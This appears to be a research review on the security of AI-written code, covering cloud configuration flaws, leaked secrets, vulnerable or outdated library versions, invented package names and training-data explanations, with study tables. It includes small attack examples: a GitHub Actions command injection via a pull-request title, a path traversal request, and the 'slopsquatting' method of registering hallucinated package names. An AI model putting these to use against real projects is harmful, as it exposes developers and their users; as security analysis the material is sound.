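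Most of these settings are harmless in the right context. Debug mode is useful on a programmer's own laptop, and a folder of product photos is meant to be public. A detector that scans only the file can't determine where the program will run, so configuration flaws are harder to count than SQL injection flaws.

Assistants now write a lot of configuration because cloud systems rely on "infrastructure as code". A programmer writes a file that lists the servers, storage and access rights, and a tool such as Terraform creates them, so nobody has to set them up through menus. If the file makes a storage folder public, anyone can access it as soon as the tool has run.

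### Generated cloud definitions

Researchers mostly check these files with scanners that compare each setting with a list of rules. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) asked seven models to write Terraform files for Amazon's cloud, using 17 tasks that involved storage, encryption keys and private networks. Some prompts did not mention security, some gave general security advice, and some named the exact rules that the scanners would apply. Each model made 170 attempts with each type of prompt. The table shows how many files passed the scanner Trivy, which means Trivy found no problem of medium or higher severity.

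| Model | Security not mentioned | General advice | Rules named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 105 | 124 of 134 valid files |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 valid files |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 valid files |

The other four were smaller open models, and none had more than six passes with any type of prompt. GPT-5.4 did worse with the rules than with general advice. Vargas and colleagues attribute this to its more elaborate files, in which Trivy could not resolve some links between components, so part of the drop may come from the scanner.

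A second scanner, Checkov, was much stricter. It passed none of the three large models' files when the prompt did not mention security, and only 23% of Claude's when the prompt named the rules. The problems it reported most often were storage without event notifications and storage without a copy in another region. Lacking a second copy might lead to data loss in a disaster, but it doesn't give outsiders access to the data. A file fails if it breaks a single rule, so these pass rates measure how often models satisfy every rule. Vargas and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit the files that failed.

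Human-written files break many of these rules too. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran the scanners Checkov, Trivy and KICS on 1,196 generated files and 634 human-written ones from public repositories. The generated files came from 100 prompts and nine models, two of which ran in several reasoning modes, making 12 setups in all. Shaw counted findings per resource (such as a server or storage folder) and compared files of similar size, because small files tend to have more findings per resource. Files from each of the 12 setups had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human-written files.

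The prompts explain part of this result. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an "open SSH port". Without those prompts, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times as many findings as the human files. Only 15 prompts left security entirely to the model. The ratio for these was 4.0, or 2.5 when an outside researcher sorted the prompts by different rules. The models' defaults are probably less secure than the human files, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

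The way the software counted resources may also have inflated the ratio. It counted an average of about one resource in each generated CloudFormation or Kubernetes file, compared with about seven in human files of the same general type, and Shaw acknowledges that it undercounted the generated ones. Undercounting makes a file's findings per resource too high and places it among the smaller files, where the gap was largest, at 4.9 times for files with a single resource. For Terraform, where the count is more reliable, the generated files averaged 4.6 findings per resource and the human ones 2.75, a ratio of 1.7. Matching the Terraform files by size would probably raise that ratio, because the generated files were about ten times as large, which lowers their findings per resource.

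The human authors also had different tasks, and many of their files are curated examples. Among the findings with a severity rating, 18% were high or critical. Only about a third of the larger models' files met the cloud providers' format requirements, so many of the others would have needed repairs before deployment.

### Server setup and chat advice

Other tools, such as Ansible, configure the software on a server once it exists. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt to ask 16 models for Ansible instructions to install the web server Tomcat. The prompt did not mention security. None of the models used Ansible's built-in vault for encrypting passwords, and all left sensitive data readable in the files. Six did not set file permissions.

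Konala and colleagues also used their own code-quality software to score the results for security from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.60, and the published figures imply an average of about 0.64 for 119 human-written versions. The difference is small, and with one attempt per model, the study can't show how often any particular model makes these mistakes.

The researchers then put detailed security rules in the prompt. Claude Opus 4's version met 95% of the 21 requirements in an industry benchmark for Tomcat, while the best human version met 24%. The human authors had not received the requirements, so the comparison tests following instructions more than skill. Twelve of the 16 models failed to produce usable code that followed the rules. Konala and colleagues count the other four as successful, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which met only 38% of the Tomcat requirements.

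Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) came closest to testing chat advice on setup, in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*. They collected flawed Ansible and Puppet scripts from GitHub, turned the patterns into 89 requests and sent these to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They checked the answers against a list of common flaws, such as empty passwords and unencrypted connections. Only 7% of each model's scripts were secure. When the request included the word "secure", the share rose to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini.

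These rates are low partly because many requests steer the model towards the flaw. For example, a request might ask for passwords to be protected with SHA1, an outdated algorithm. The list of flaws also includes comments such as "TODO", which may only hint at unfinished work. How often the models objected is a more useful measure. GPT-4o wrote an insecure script without warning the user for 75% of the requests, and with a warning for another 17%. For Gemini, the figures were 56% and 37%. A warning helps only if the user reads it, since the script is just as insecure.

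### Automated builds and access rights

Many projects have a workflow file that tells a service such as GitHub Actions what to do when someone changes the code, for instance run the tests and publish a new release. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) examined 33,596 changes proposed by five coding agents. About a quarter of the changes modified files in YAML, the format these workflows use. The study looked at how often agents change such files and whether the builds succeed, but a build can succeed with unsafe settings.

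One possible flaw closely resembles SQL injection. Suppose a workflow prints the title of each pull request (a proposed change to the project) with this line:

```yaml
run: echo "Title: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
```

GitHub pastes the title into the command before the command runs. If a stranger proposes a change titled `";id;echo "`, the build server ends the first command early and runs `id`. That only displays the current user's name, but an attacker could insert a harmful command the same way.

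Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, turned 20,010 Stack Overflow questions into requests for workflow files. They sent the requests to four models and checked the files with ARGUS, a static analyser for this type of flaw. ARGUS flagged 2.2% of the files from GPT-4o mini, 1.3% from GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 0.1% from each of two Llama 3.1 models. These low rates are not very reassuring, because the flaw can occur only in workflows that use text from outsiders, and most build questions probably don't call for such a workflow.

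A much more common problem was that the files relied on plugins that did not exist. Li and Gao could not find 70% to 96% of the plugins the models named. A workflow that names a missing plugin normally just fails. But 15% to 35% of the missing plugins' accounts, depending on the model, were open to takeover. An attacker could register one of those account names and publish a malicious plugin under it, which the build server would then run. All four models are now old, and current ones may invent far fewer plugins.

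Workflows can also have more access than they need. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) gives the example of a job in the automation project n8n that had write access to the project. An attacker who took over any script in that job could change the project's code.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) provides the best evidence on access rights in real projects. The researchers collected 349,156 infrastructure pull requests on GitHub, had GPT-6 Luna label about 231,000 of them, and corrected the rates with a human check of a small sample. Access rights became broader in 9.8% of human pull requests, 9.5% of those that openly identified an agent, and 14.2% of those in which only the individual commits showed an agent's involvement. Broader access isn't necessarily a flaw, since a new service needs some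 permissions. The researchers could not establish that the 14.2% differs from the human rate. They also found that agents and people introduced other configuration problems equally often, but these concerned wasted resources and maintenance, not security.

Researchers have the least data on database access rules, which are settings such as "customers may read only their own orders". These rules matter most on websites where the visitor's browser connects directly to the database, because nothing else protects the data there. A single CVE entry covers the missing rules on websites built with Lovable. It shows that the problem is real, but not how often models cause it. None of the studies of generated infrastructure above gives a rate for Docker files, either.

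### Secrets in public commits

A secret is any password or key that gives a program access to another service. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports a leak rate of 3.2% for public GitHub commits made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets.

The comparison group, "all public commits", includes commits made with Claude Code and other assistants, which makes the gap between assisted and human work look smaller than it is. If a tenth of all commits were assisted and leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, the rest would have to leak them at about 1.3% to give an average of 1.5%.

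Claude Code could also look worse than it is because its commits may be longer, and GitGuardian's figures do not adjust for length. In Barrak and colleagues' data on infrastructure changes, the median pull request with agent traces in its commits changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for the median human one, and both typically had two commits. If every line is equally likely to contain a secret, commits a little over twice as long would raise the rate from 1.5% to 3.2%. However, infrastructure changes may not be typical.

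The comparison group also includes automated commits, such as routine library updates, which rarely involve a password. Bots opened 32% of the pull requests that Barrak and colleagues studied. If a third of all public commits were automated and leaked nothing, the leak rate for the remaining commits would be about 2.3%, and much of the gap would disappear.

People may also use Claude Code for different projects. Someone who programs with an AI agent may be more likely to build an application that uses AI, which needs a key. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than a year earlier. GitGuardian also notes in its full report that more non-developers are building applications, and beginners may not know to keep keys out of public code. In some cases the user may have put the key in the file before the agent saw it. GitGuardian warns against reading the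 gap as "a simple tool failure", since developers remain in control.

It is also unclear what the rates measure. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) describes them as the share of commits that leaked a secret. But GitGuardian counted 28.6 million new secrets in 1.94 billion public commits in 2025, which also works out to 1.5%. The rates may therefore be secrets per commit, in which case a settings file with ten keys would count ten times.

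The overall trend gives little sign that assistants have made leaks more frequent. New secrets grew by 34% in 2025, but public commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. A higher rate among assisted commits might not show in this average if they were a small share of the total.

### The quick-start explanation

A popular explanation for insecure settings is that models learned them from tutorials and quick-start guides. Tutorial writers want readers to have a working program within minutes, so their examples use a simple password and skip the access rules. Readers are supposed to change the password and add the rules later. A model trained on many such examples may reproduce them, and it usually has no information about whether the program will run on a laptop or a public server.

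Some evidence suggests that insecure settings are common in public code. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey that found administrator rights granted by default in 84.5% of the Terraform repositories it examined. But a single lapse can be enough for a repository to be counted, and the survey covers public projects in general, so it doesn't show that tutorials are the source.

The missing vaults in Konala and colleagues' experiment fit the explanation well. A plain-text password works immediately, while an encrypted one doesn't work until the user supplies the decryption key. But a model trained to produce working code might also write passwords in plain text without having seen any tutorials.

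Shaw suggests that the training data is responsible because models from six companies had such similar results. This is conjecture, and the results are less similar once the prompts that asked for insecure settings are removed. Models that simply reproduced typical public code should also do about as badly as the people who wrote it, but these models did several times worse than Shaw's human sample. Training data can explain that gap only if the models draw on sloppier code than the sample, which is possible because the sample consists of reference and production-style files.

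Firouzi and colleagues compared the two chat models' answers with accepted answers on Stack Overflow. Text similarity was 73% between the two models' answers but only 41% between the models' answers and the accepted ones. This is weak evidence against direct copying from the site. It does not rule out learned insecure habits, because two scripts can share an insecure setting but little other text.

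The idea that models lack information about where the program will run has been tested even less. Shaw told every model to act as a senior cloud engineer and write "production-ready" files, and the models still produced many findings. So saying in general terms that the code is for production is not enough to prevent them, but it leaves out details that matter, such as who should be able to reach the server and which data is private.

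To test directly whether missing information causes the insecure settings, researchers could give a model the same task several times and change only the description of where the program will run, from a private laptop to a public server with customer data. If it does, the insecure settings should be much rarer when the description specifies the public server. To test the role of tutorials, they would also need to compare the models' settings with those in tutorials and in production code for the same software.

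## Outdated and vulnerable library versions, and the role of the knowledge cutoff

A program with sound code and careful settings can still be insecure because of the libraries it installs. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a working Python program in which a model specified version 41.0.3 of `cryptography`, a library for encrypting data. That version installs without an error or a warning, but it has seven known vulnerabilities.

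Instead of pinning an exact version with `cryptography==41.0.3`, a project can write `cryptography>=41.0.3` to allow that version or any newer one, or just `cryptography`, which normally installs the newest release. But programmers have good reason to pin versions, because a new release can break a working program.

A vulnerable library doesn't always make the program vulnerable, because the flaw may be in a function that the program never calls. Wang and colleagues checked only whether each version had a CVE number, so their rates are an upper limit on how often an attacker could exploit these versions.

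### The PinTrace experiment

Wang and colleagues built PinTrace, a set of 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow questions posted since 2020. They gave every task to ten models in two prompt styles. One asked for a comment with the version number next to each imported library. The other asked for a separate `requirements.txt` file, where Python projects usually list their libraries. The researchers then looked up each version in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, as it stood in February 2026.

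| Model | Libraries given a version (comments) | Tasks with a known vulnerability (comments) | Libraries given a version (file) | Tasks with a known vulnerability (file) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 46.2% | 6% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 50.5% | 15% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 50.7% | 8% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72% | 55.7% | 46% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27% | 36.7% | 59% | 44.3% |

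With comments, the ten models had at least one known vulnerability in 36.7% to 55.7% of all 1,000 tasks, including those where the model gave no version. Wang and colleagues drew the tasks only from questions about libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, so the rate for ordinary Python programs is probably lower.

The models did not choose all of these vulnerable versions. When a model gave no version, the researchers counted the newest release as of February 2026, which an installer would have fetched then. GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6% of the libraries in its requirements files, so most of the vulnerable libraries behind its 28.1% must be newest releases. The difference between 28.1% and 46.2% is a better estimate of the harm GPT-5.4 did by writing version numbers from memory.

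The same rule probably explains why Wang and colleagues list `django==6.0.1` as the most common vulnerable choice, with 400 uses across all ten models. The result is odd because Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the cutoffs of nine of the models, and the researchers also found that GPT-5.4 never named a release from after its cutoff.

When models wrote library versions in comments, they named a few releases far more often than others. For `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the version comments named 2.31.0, although more than 50 releases exist. For the Django REST framework, 73% named 3.14.0, and for the numerical library `numpy`, 43% named 1.24.3. If one of these releases has a flaw, a large share of the programs that models write with that library will have it too.

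A programmer would notice many of the bad versions immediately and probably change them. About 11% of the version numbers in comments matched no published release, and other versions failed to install together or needed an older Python. In 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on the model, everything installed, the code passed an automatic check against the library's functions, and at least one version was vulnerable. These cases are the most like `cryptography==41.0.3`.

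Wang and colleagues also report that 63% to 75% of the vulnerable versions had a high or critical severity rating, compared with 29% of all vulnerability records for Python libraries. They suggest that models tend to choose versions with especially severe flaws, but the gap may exist only because old versions have accumulated several flaws each. A version probably gets the rating of its worst flaw, and if 29% of flaws are severe, a version with four unrelated flaws has a 75% chance of having at least one severe flaw (1 − 0.71⁴).

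### How much the knowledge cutoff explains

Wang and colleagues found that 72% to 91% of the vulnerabilities in the library versions each model chose, depending on the model, were public before its knowledge cutoff. At most 9% to 28% became public too late for the model to have read about them, though these must explain some of the bad choices. The percentages count each vulnerability once, however often the model chose an affected version, so they don't show what share of the bad choices the later disclosures explain.

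The versions were also old compared with the training data. The median version came out 9 to 31 months before the model's cutoff:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Median release date of chosen versions | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | April 2024 (from the model) | July 2023 | 9 months |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024 (from the model) | March 2023 | 21 months |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024 (from the model) | May 2023 | 19 months |
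| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | About April 2024 | 16 months |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026 (from the model) | June 2023 | 31 months |

Both ends of this range are doubtful. Where developers publish no cutoff, Wang and colleagues used the date the model gave when asked, which is unreliable. Qwen3.5-397B came out in February 2026, so a cutoff of January 2026 is hard to believe. The 91% also comes from this model, while the 72% comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a published cutoff.

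A later knowledge cutoff doesn't reliably lead to newer library versions. Four of these five models favoured versions released between March and July 2023, although their stated cutoffs are up to 21 months apart. The fifth, GPT-5.4, chose newer versions, but these were still 16 months older than its published cutoff.

The age of the questions may have contributed to the lag. About three quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022, and a model might choose a version that suits an old question. This can't be the whole explanation, because the typical version was newer than the typical question.

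The knowledge cutoff explains even less about old types of vulnerability. SQL injection and its standard defence, query parameters, are both decades old, and every current model was trained on plenty of text about them. When a model builds a database command by joining pieces of text, the cause must be something else, such as insecure examples in its training data or a failure to apply a defence it was trained on.

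### Why models prefer old releases

Wang and colleagues think the main cause is how often each version appears in the training text. Suppose 1,000 new public files mention each release every month. The training data could then include 24,000 files that mention a release from two years before the cutoff, but only 1,000 that mention a release from the last month. A model that predicts likely text will write the older version far more often, even though both are in the data.

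The older release has also had two more years in which people could find flaws in it. News of a flaw usually appears in a security advisory and perhaps some articles, but the thousands of existing files that specify that version stay the same. A model trained on reports of the flaw may therefore still have learned that this version is the usual one.

This would explain why models from different companies chose the same releases, but Wang and colleagues did not count version numbers in any training data. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge in language models, provides more direct evidence. It searched the public training data of one model, OLMo, and found that older research reviews appeared more often than newer ones.

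*Dated Data* (2024) describes a way to estimate a model's knowledge cutoff without seeing its training data, by measuring how well the model predicts successive versions of the same document. The version it predicts best marks its "effective cutoff" for that document, which can be earlier than the cutoff its developer states. A model with a stated cutoff of 2025 could therefore have an effective cutoff of 2023 for a library's version numbers.

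Models show a similar preference when they choose between libraries. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), eight models often overlooked fast-growing newer libraries, and none of them used Polars, a data-analysis library from 2020. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that the libraries models recommended had a median age of more than seven years. This preference is not a security problem in itself, because an old library with active maintainers may well be safer than a new one. An old release of that library, however, still contains the flaws it shipped with.

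### Asking for safe versions and supplying them

Wang and colleagues tried two main remedies. They first added an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. Then they gave the model a list with a specific version for each library. This was the newest release with no known vulnerabilities or, if every release had some, the one with the fewest.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked for safe versions | Given safe versions |
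|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

(Share of tasks with at least one known vulnerability, with versions in comments.)

The instruction made almost no difference. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because the models have read about many of the flaws but can't connect them to version numbers while writing code. The models may instead never have learned which versions each flaw affects. In either case, the instruction doesn't include the facts the model needs to follow it.

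The list helped a great deal, but some vulnerable versions remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release free of known vulnerabilities and the models sometimes added libraries that were not on the list. The list also made the programs work more often. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with tests, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs that passed rose from 7% to 46%, mainly because the libraries now installed successfully.

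Such a list starts to go out of date as soon as someone makes it. A model that can use tools could instead check the package registry, the public service that stores a language's libraries, for the current release each time.

### Agents that can look up the current release

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested whether coding agents choose outdated library versions when the prompt describes a feature without mentioning libraries. They wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six package systems, and ran each task three times with Claude Code using Claude Opus 5.5 and three times with OpenCode using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They called a version stale if the project's settings ruled out the newest release. They excluded runs in which the agent never used the library that the task was meant to elicit.

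| Package system | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

Each model had the same training data and cutoff for every package system, so neither alone can explain the large differences between systems. In the first four systems, an agent can add a library by name with a command such as `npm install`, which finds the newest release. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents wrote the plugin versions from memory.

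The Maven runs show that an agent's habits matter. Opus checked the registry in 24 of its 30 runs, while DeepSeek did so in only 14 and wrote most library versions from memory. In all three runs of one task, DeepSeek chose version 5.11.4 of a testing library whose newest release was 6.1.3.

These rates measure age, not vulnerability. A typical stale line for GitHub Actions was `actions/checkout@v4`, when the newest version was 7.0.1. The `v4` label usually points to the latest 4.x release, so the project can still receive security fixes if the maintainers still support that series. Excluding GitHub Actions, the share of stale runs falls to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Some of the remaining stale versions were deliberate choices. For example, both agents used an old Kotlin release for a project that had to run on Java 7.

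Looking up the version does not always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service that returned outdated results. In another run, it found that the newest release of a MySQL library was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, enforces the check by intercepting each change to the project's list of libraries and comparing the versions with the registry. If a version is stale, YUL rejects the change and tells the agent which release to use. Among runs that began with a stale version, 93% of those with Opus and 96% of those with DeepSeek ended with the newest release.

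The failures show that the cutoff can also make a model distrust corrections. YUL recommends releases that came out after DeepSeek's training, and in 11 runs DeepSeek suspected that the message was an attack. In one, it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist" and that someone might have planted the text. Opus never suspected an attack, probably because Claude Code tells the model to treat these messages as coming from the user, while OpenCode presents them as an unexplained error. Distrusting unfamiliar instructions is generally sensible, so the harness needs to make clear where a correction comes from.

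The newest release isn't always the safest. Attackers sometimes take over a library and publish a malicious update, so some teams wait several days before installing new releases. A tool that allows only the newest version removes that delay. Checking versions against a vulnerability database, as Wang and colleagues did for their list, would allow slightly older releases with no reported flaws.

### Which versions human programmers choose

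People also use many outdated libraries. Sharma and colleagues cite a study in which 81.5% of software systems kept outdated libraries, and a 2026 industry report in which the median library was 278 days behind its latest major version. Most of these libraries were current when a programmer chose them and became outdated because nobody updated them. An AI agent that writes a version number from memory can start a project with a library that is already outdated.

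*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared the library versions chosen by coding agents and by people. It examined every version added or updated in 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people, all from popular GitHub projects. A version counted as vulnerable only if the flaw was public when the pull request was opened.

| | Agents | People |
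|---|---|---|
| Library versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| Vulnerable choices for which a patched version existed | 87% | 83% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a new major version to fix | 37% | 13% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed minus vulnerabilities introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose vulnerable versions about 1.5 times as often as people did. Their choices were also harder to fix, since upgrading to a new major version often means changing the program. This fits the idea that agents recall very old releases.

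But the two groups were probably doing different work. The human pull requests added or updated about six libraries each on average, compared with only about one for the agents' pull requests. Many of the people may have been doing routine updates to move to newer and safer releases. Singla and colleagues warn that they don't know whether the tasks were comparable, and treat the human figures only as context.

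The 2.46% rate is far below the rates in PinTrace for several reasons. It is a share of library versions rather than tasks, it includes libraries with no recorded vulnerabilities, and it excludes flaws that became known later. Agents can also use install commands, while the PinTrace prompt asked for version numbers, which the models had to write from memory. Nobody has given people the same test, but few programmers could recall safe version numbers either.

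The two studies also disagree about how easy the flaws are to fix. Wang and colleagues found that 95% of the vulnerable versions had no release free of known vulnerabilities within the same major version. Singla and colleagues found that a bug-fix or minor update was enough for 58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Part of the difference is that Singla and colleagues only required the update to fix the flaw in question, not to be free of all known vulnerabilities.

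### Outdated programming interfaces

When maintainers of a library want to replace a function, they usually mark it as deprecated, to tell programmers to stop using it, and remove it some releases later. According to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), an earlier study of eight Python libraries found deprecated functions in 25% to 38% of cases. The best models succeeded only about half the time on GitChameleon 2.0, a test of writing code for a particular library version.

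The likely cause is the same as for version numbers. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that training data contains code for both old and new versions of a library, so a model can keep suggesting a deprecated function even after learning its replacement.

Most deprecated functions are only a nuisance, but some are insecure. For instance, Python's old `ssl.wrap_socket` function opened an encrypted connection without checking that the certificate matched the server's hostname. Outdated code can also keep a project on an old release, because an update would remove a function the code still calls.

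### Invented package names

Models also name libraries that have never existed. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript programs and checked the package names against the registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

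An attacker can exploit this by asking a model many programming questions, collecting the names of packages it suggests that don't exist, and registering malicious packages under those names. Anyone can register a name on the Python or JavaScript package registry for free. If a model later suggests one of these packages and a programmer installs it, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. Seth Larson suggested the name "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

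The attack is practical because models often repeat the same invented names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name appeared in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can find the names that recur by running the same prompts repeatedly.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. This is close to the rate for commercial models in 2024, and the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the others. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

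It is hard to tell whether the rate has really stayed the same, because the counting methods differ. Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the packages a program needed. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth after a stricter check, mostly because some of the names counted as invented were correct. In Python, the name in the code can differ from the name in the registry. For example, a program imports `sklearn`, but the package is called `scikit-learn`. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that counting Python's built-in modules as inventions can raise a measured rate by up to 9.4 percentage points.

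The cutoff plays a small part in invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented more names when asked about recent topics, but more recent training data would not make the invented packages exist. Churilov suggests that models pick up informal names from tutorials and apply naming habits too broadly, which would also explain why different models invent the same names.

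Attackers have made little use of these names so far. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 had been registered about six months later, and one of those packages is known to have contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Defences that rely on the model have had mixed results. Li and Gao roughly halved the rate of invented packages by telling the model to confirm that each package existed and then rewrite the code. Djire and colleagues gave small open models information from the registry, which lowered the rate in 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

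A tool such as YUL can reject any package that is missing from the registry, but this works only until an attacker registers the name. After that, a tool that checks only whether a package exists and how old its version is would accept the package and recommend the attacker's latest release. Detecting the malicious package would require other information, such as how long it has existed, who publishes it and how many projects use it.

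## How far insecure training data explains insecure output

The most common explanation for insecure AI-written code is that models learned from insecure code written by people. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that a model trained on public code "reproduces the insecurity of that corpus". *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* similarly treats pretraining as the stage that gives a model its "foundational security characteristics".

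Insecure training data explains insecure output only if public code contains many flaws, models reproduce the most common patterns in their training data, and changing that data changes the vulnerability rate. The third condition matters most, because the first two could be true even if a model writes insecure code for some other reason.

### Flaws in the code that models learn from

The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so researchers look for flaws in open collections of public code. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran the static analyser Bandit on Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection taken from GitHub. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran Semgrep on a much larger set from The Stack. Semgrep found a quality problem in 5% of the functions, and about a fifth of those flagged had a security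 issue.

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) searched the history of nearly all public projects for later versions of files from The Stack v2, a pretraining dataset. In the cleaned edition of the dataset, 19,944 files had a later version that fixed a known vulnerability.

| Collection | What counted as a flaw | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet | A Bandit warning | 6.1% |
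| 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack | A Semgrep security warning | About 1% |
| 87 million files from The Stack v2 | A later version that fixes a CVE | 0.02% |

Differences in definition explain much of the spread. For example, Bandit warns about web requests without a time limit, which Improta and colleagues count as poor practice but not a security issue. The 0.02% is a minimum, because most flaws never get a CVE number, and programmers don't always mention the number when they fix a flaw that has one. Also, about half of the files hadn't changed since they were created, so any flaws in them were still there.

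Insecure examples could make up 6% or less of the training data and still explain vulnerability rates of 40% or more, since those rates come from tasks chosen because a flaw is likely. Suppose 2% of public functions put a user's text into a database command, and half of those do it insecurely, by joining text. Only 1% of public functions would then contain the flaw, but a model that imitated them would write it in half of its database tasks. Testing the first premise properly requires the share of insecure examples among functions where the flaw is possible, which none of these three studies measured.

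The way a model picks each continuation can also make its code insecure more often than the training data. A model that always picks the most likely continuation will write the insecure version every time if 60% of the relevant examples are insecure, and never if only 40% are. Most assistants pick with some randomness, so their rates of insecure code should fall somewhere between these extremes and the rate in the data.

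### A file server copied for fifteen years

Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, followed one insecure pattern from online examples into real projects and then into chatbots' answers. The pattern is a short JavaScript program that lets web visitors download files from a folder. It finds each file by joining the folder's name to the path in the visitor's request:

```js
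const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
```

If the folder is `/home/myapp/` and the visitor asks for `../../etc/passwd`, each `..` moves up one level, so the program sends `/etc/passwd`, a system file outside the folder. This flaw is called path traversal.

The oldest copy the researchers found was posted in 2010 on GitHub's service for sharing snippets. A developer pointed out the flaw in 2012, but others later tested the code and insisted that it was safe. They had probably used a web browser or the download tool curl, which by default remove the dots before sending a request, but an attacker can use a tool that leaves them in. By the end of 2015 the code had reached Stack Overflow, on a page that people have since viewed more than 758,000 times. Several programming courses also taught it.

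Akhoundali and colleagues then searched GitHub for projects with similar code, ran those they could start automatically, and attacked them. The attack worked on 1,756 projects. The true number of vulnerable projects is probably higher, because many projects would not start and GitHub limits the number of search results.

Finally, the researchers asked eight chatbots, ten times each, to write a file server without outside libraries. Of the 80 programs, 76 were vulnerable. After they asked the chatbots to make their programs secure, 42 were still vulnerable. In a separate test, they asked for a secure server from the start, and 56 of 80 programs were vulnerable. The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and early versions of Copilot, so these rates are weak evidence about models in late 2026.

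The researchers conclude that the chatbots learned the pattern from public code, which is plausible because the pattern is so common. But joining the two names is also the obvious way to write the program, and the result passes any ordinary test. The first person to write it this way presumably made the mistake without copying it. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, 71% of the people working without an assistant also failed to restrict a program to one folder.

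Akhoundali and colleagues tested whether the answers could be exploited but did not check whether they matched the published snippet. Matches in details that don't affect how the program works, such as variable names, would be better evidence of copying. Two programmers who make the same mistake independently are unlikely to choose all the same names.

### Mistakes that different models share

If models learn their flaws from the same public code, models from different companies should make similar mistakes, and they do. In Tihanyi and colleagues' collection of 331,000 C programs, all nine models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem also cites two 2026 experiments in which separate coding agents often failed in the same places, and Goel and colleagues' finding that models' errors overlap more as the models become more capable.

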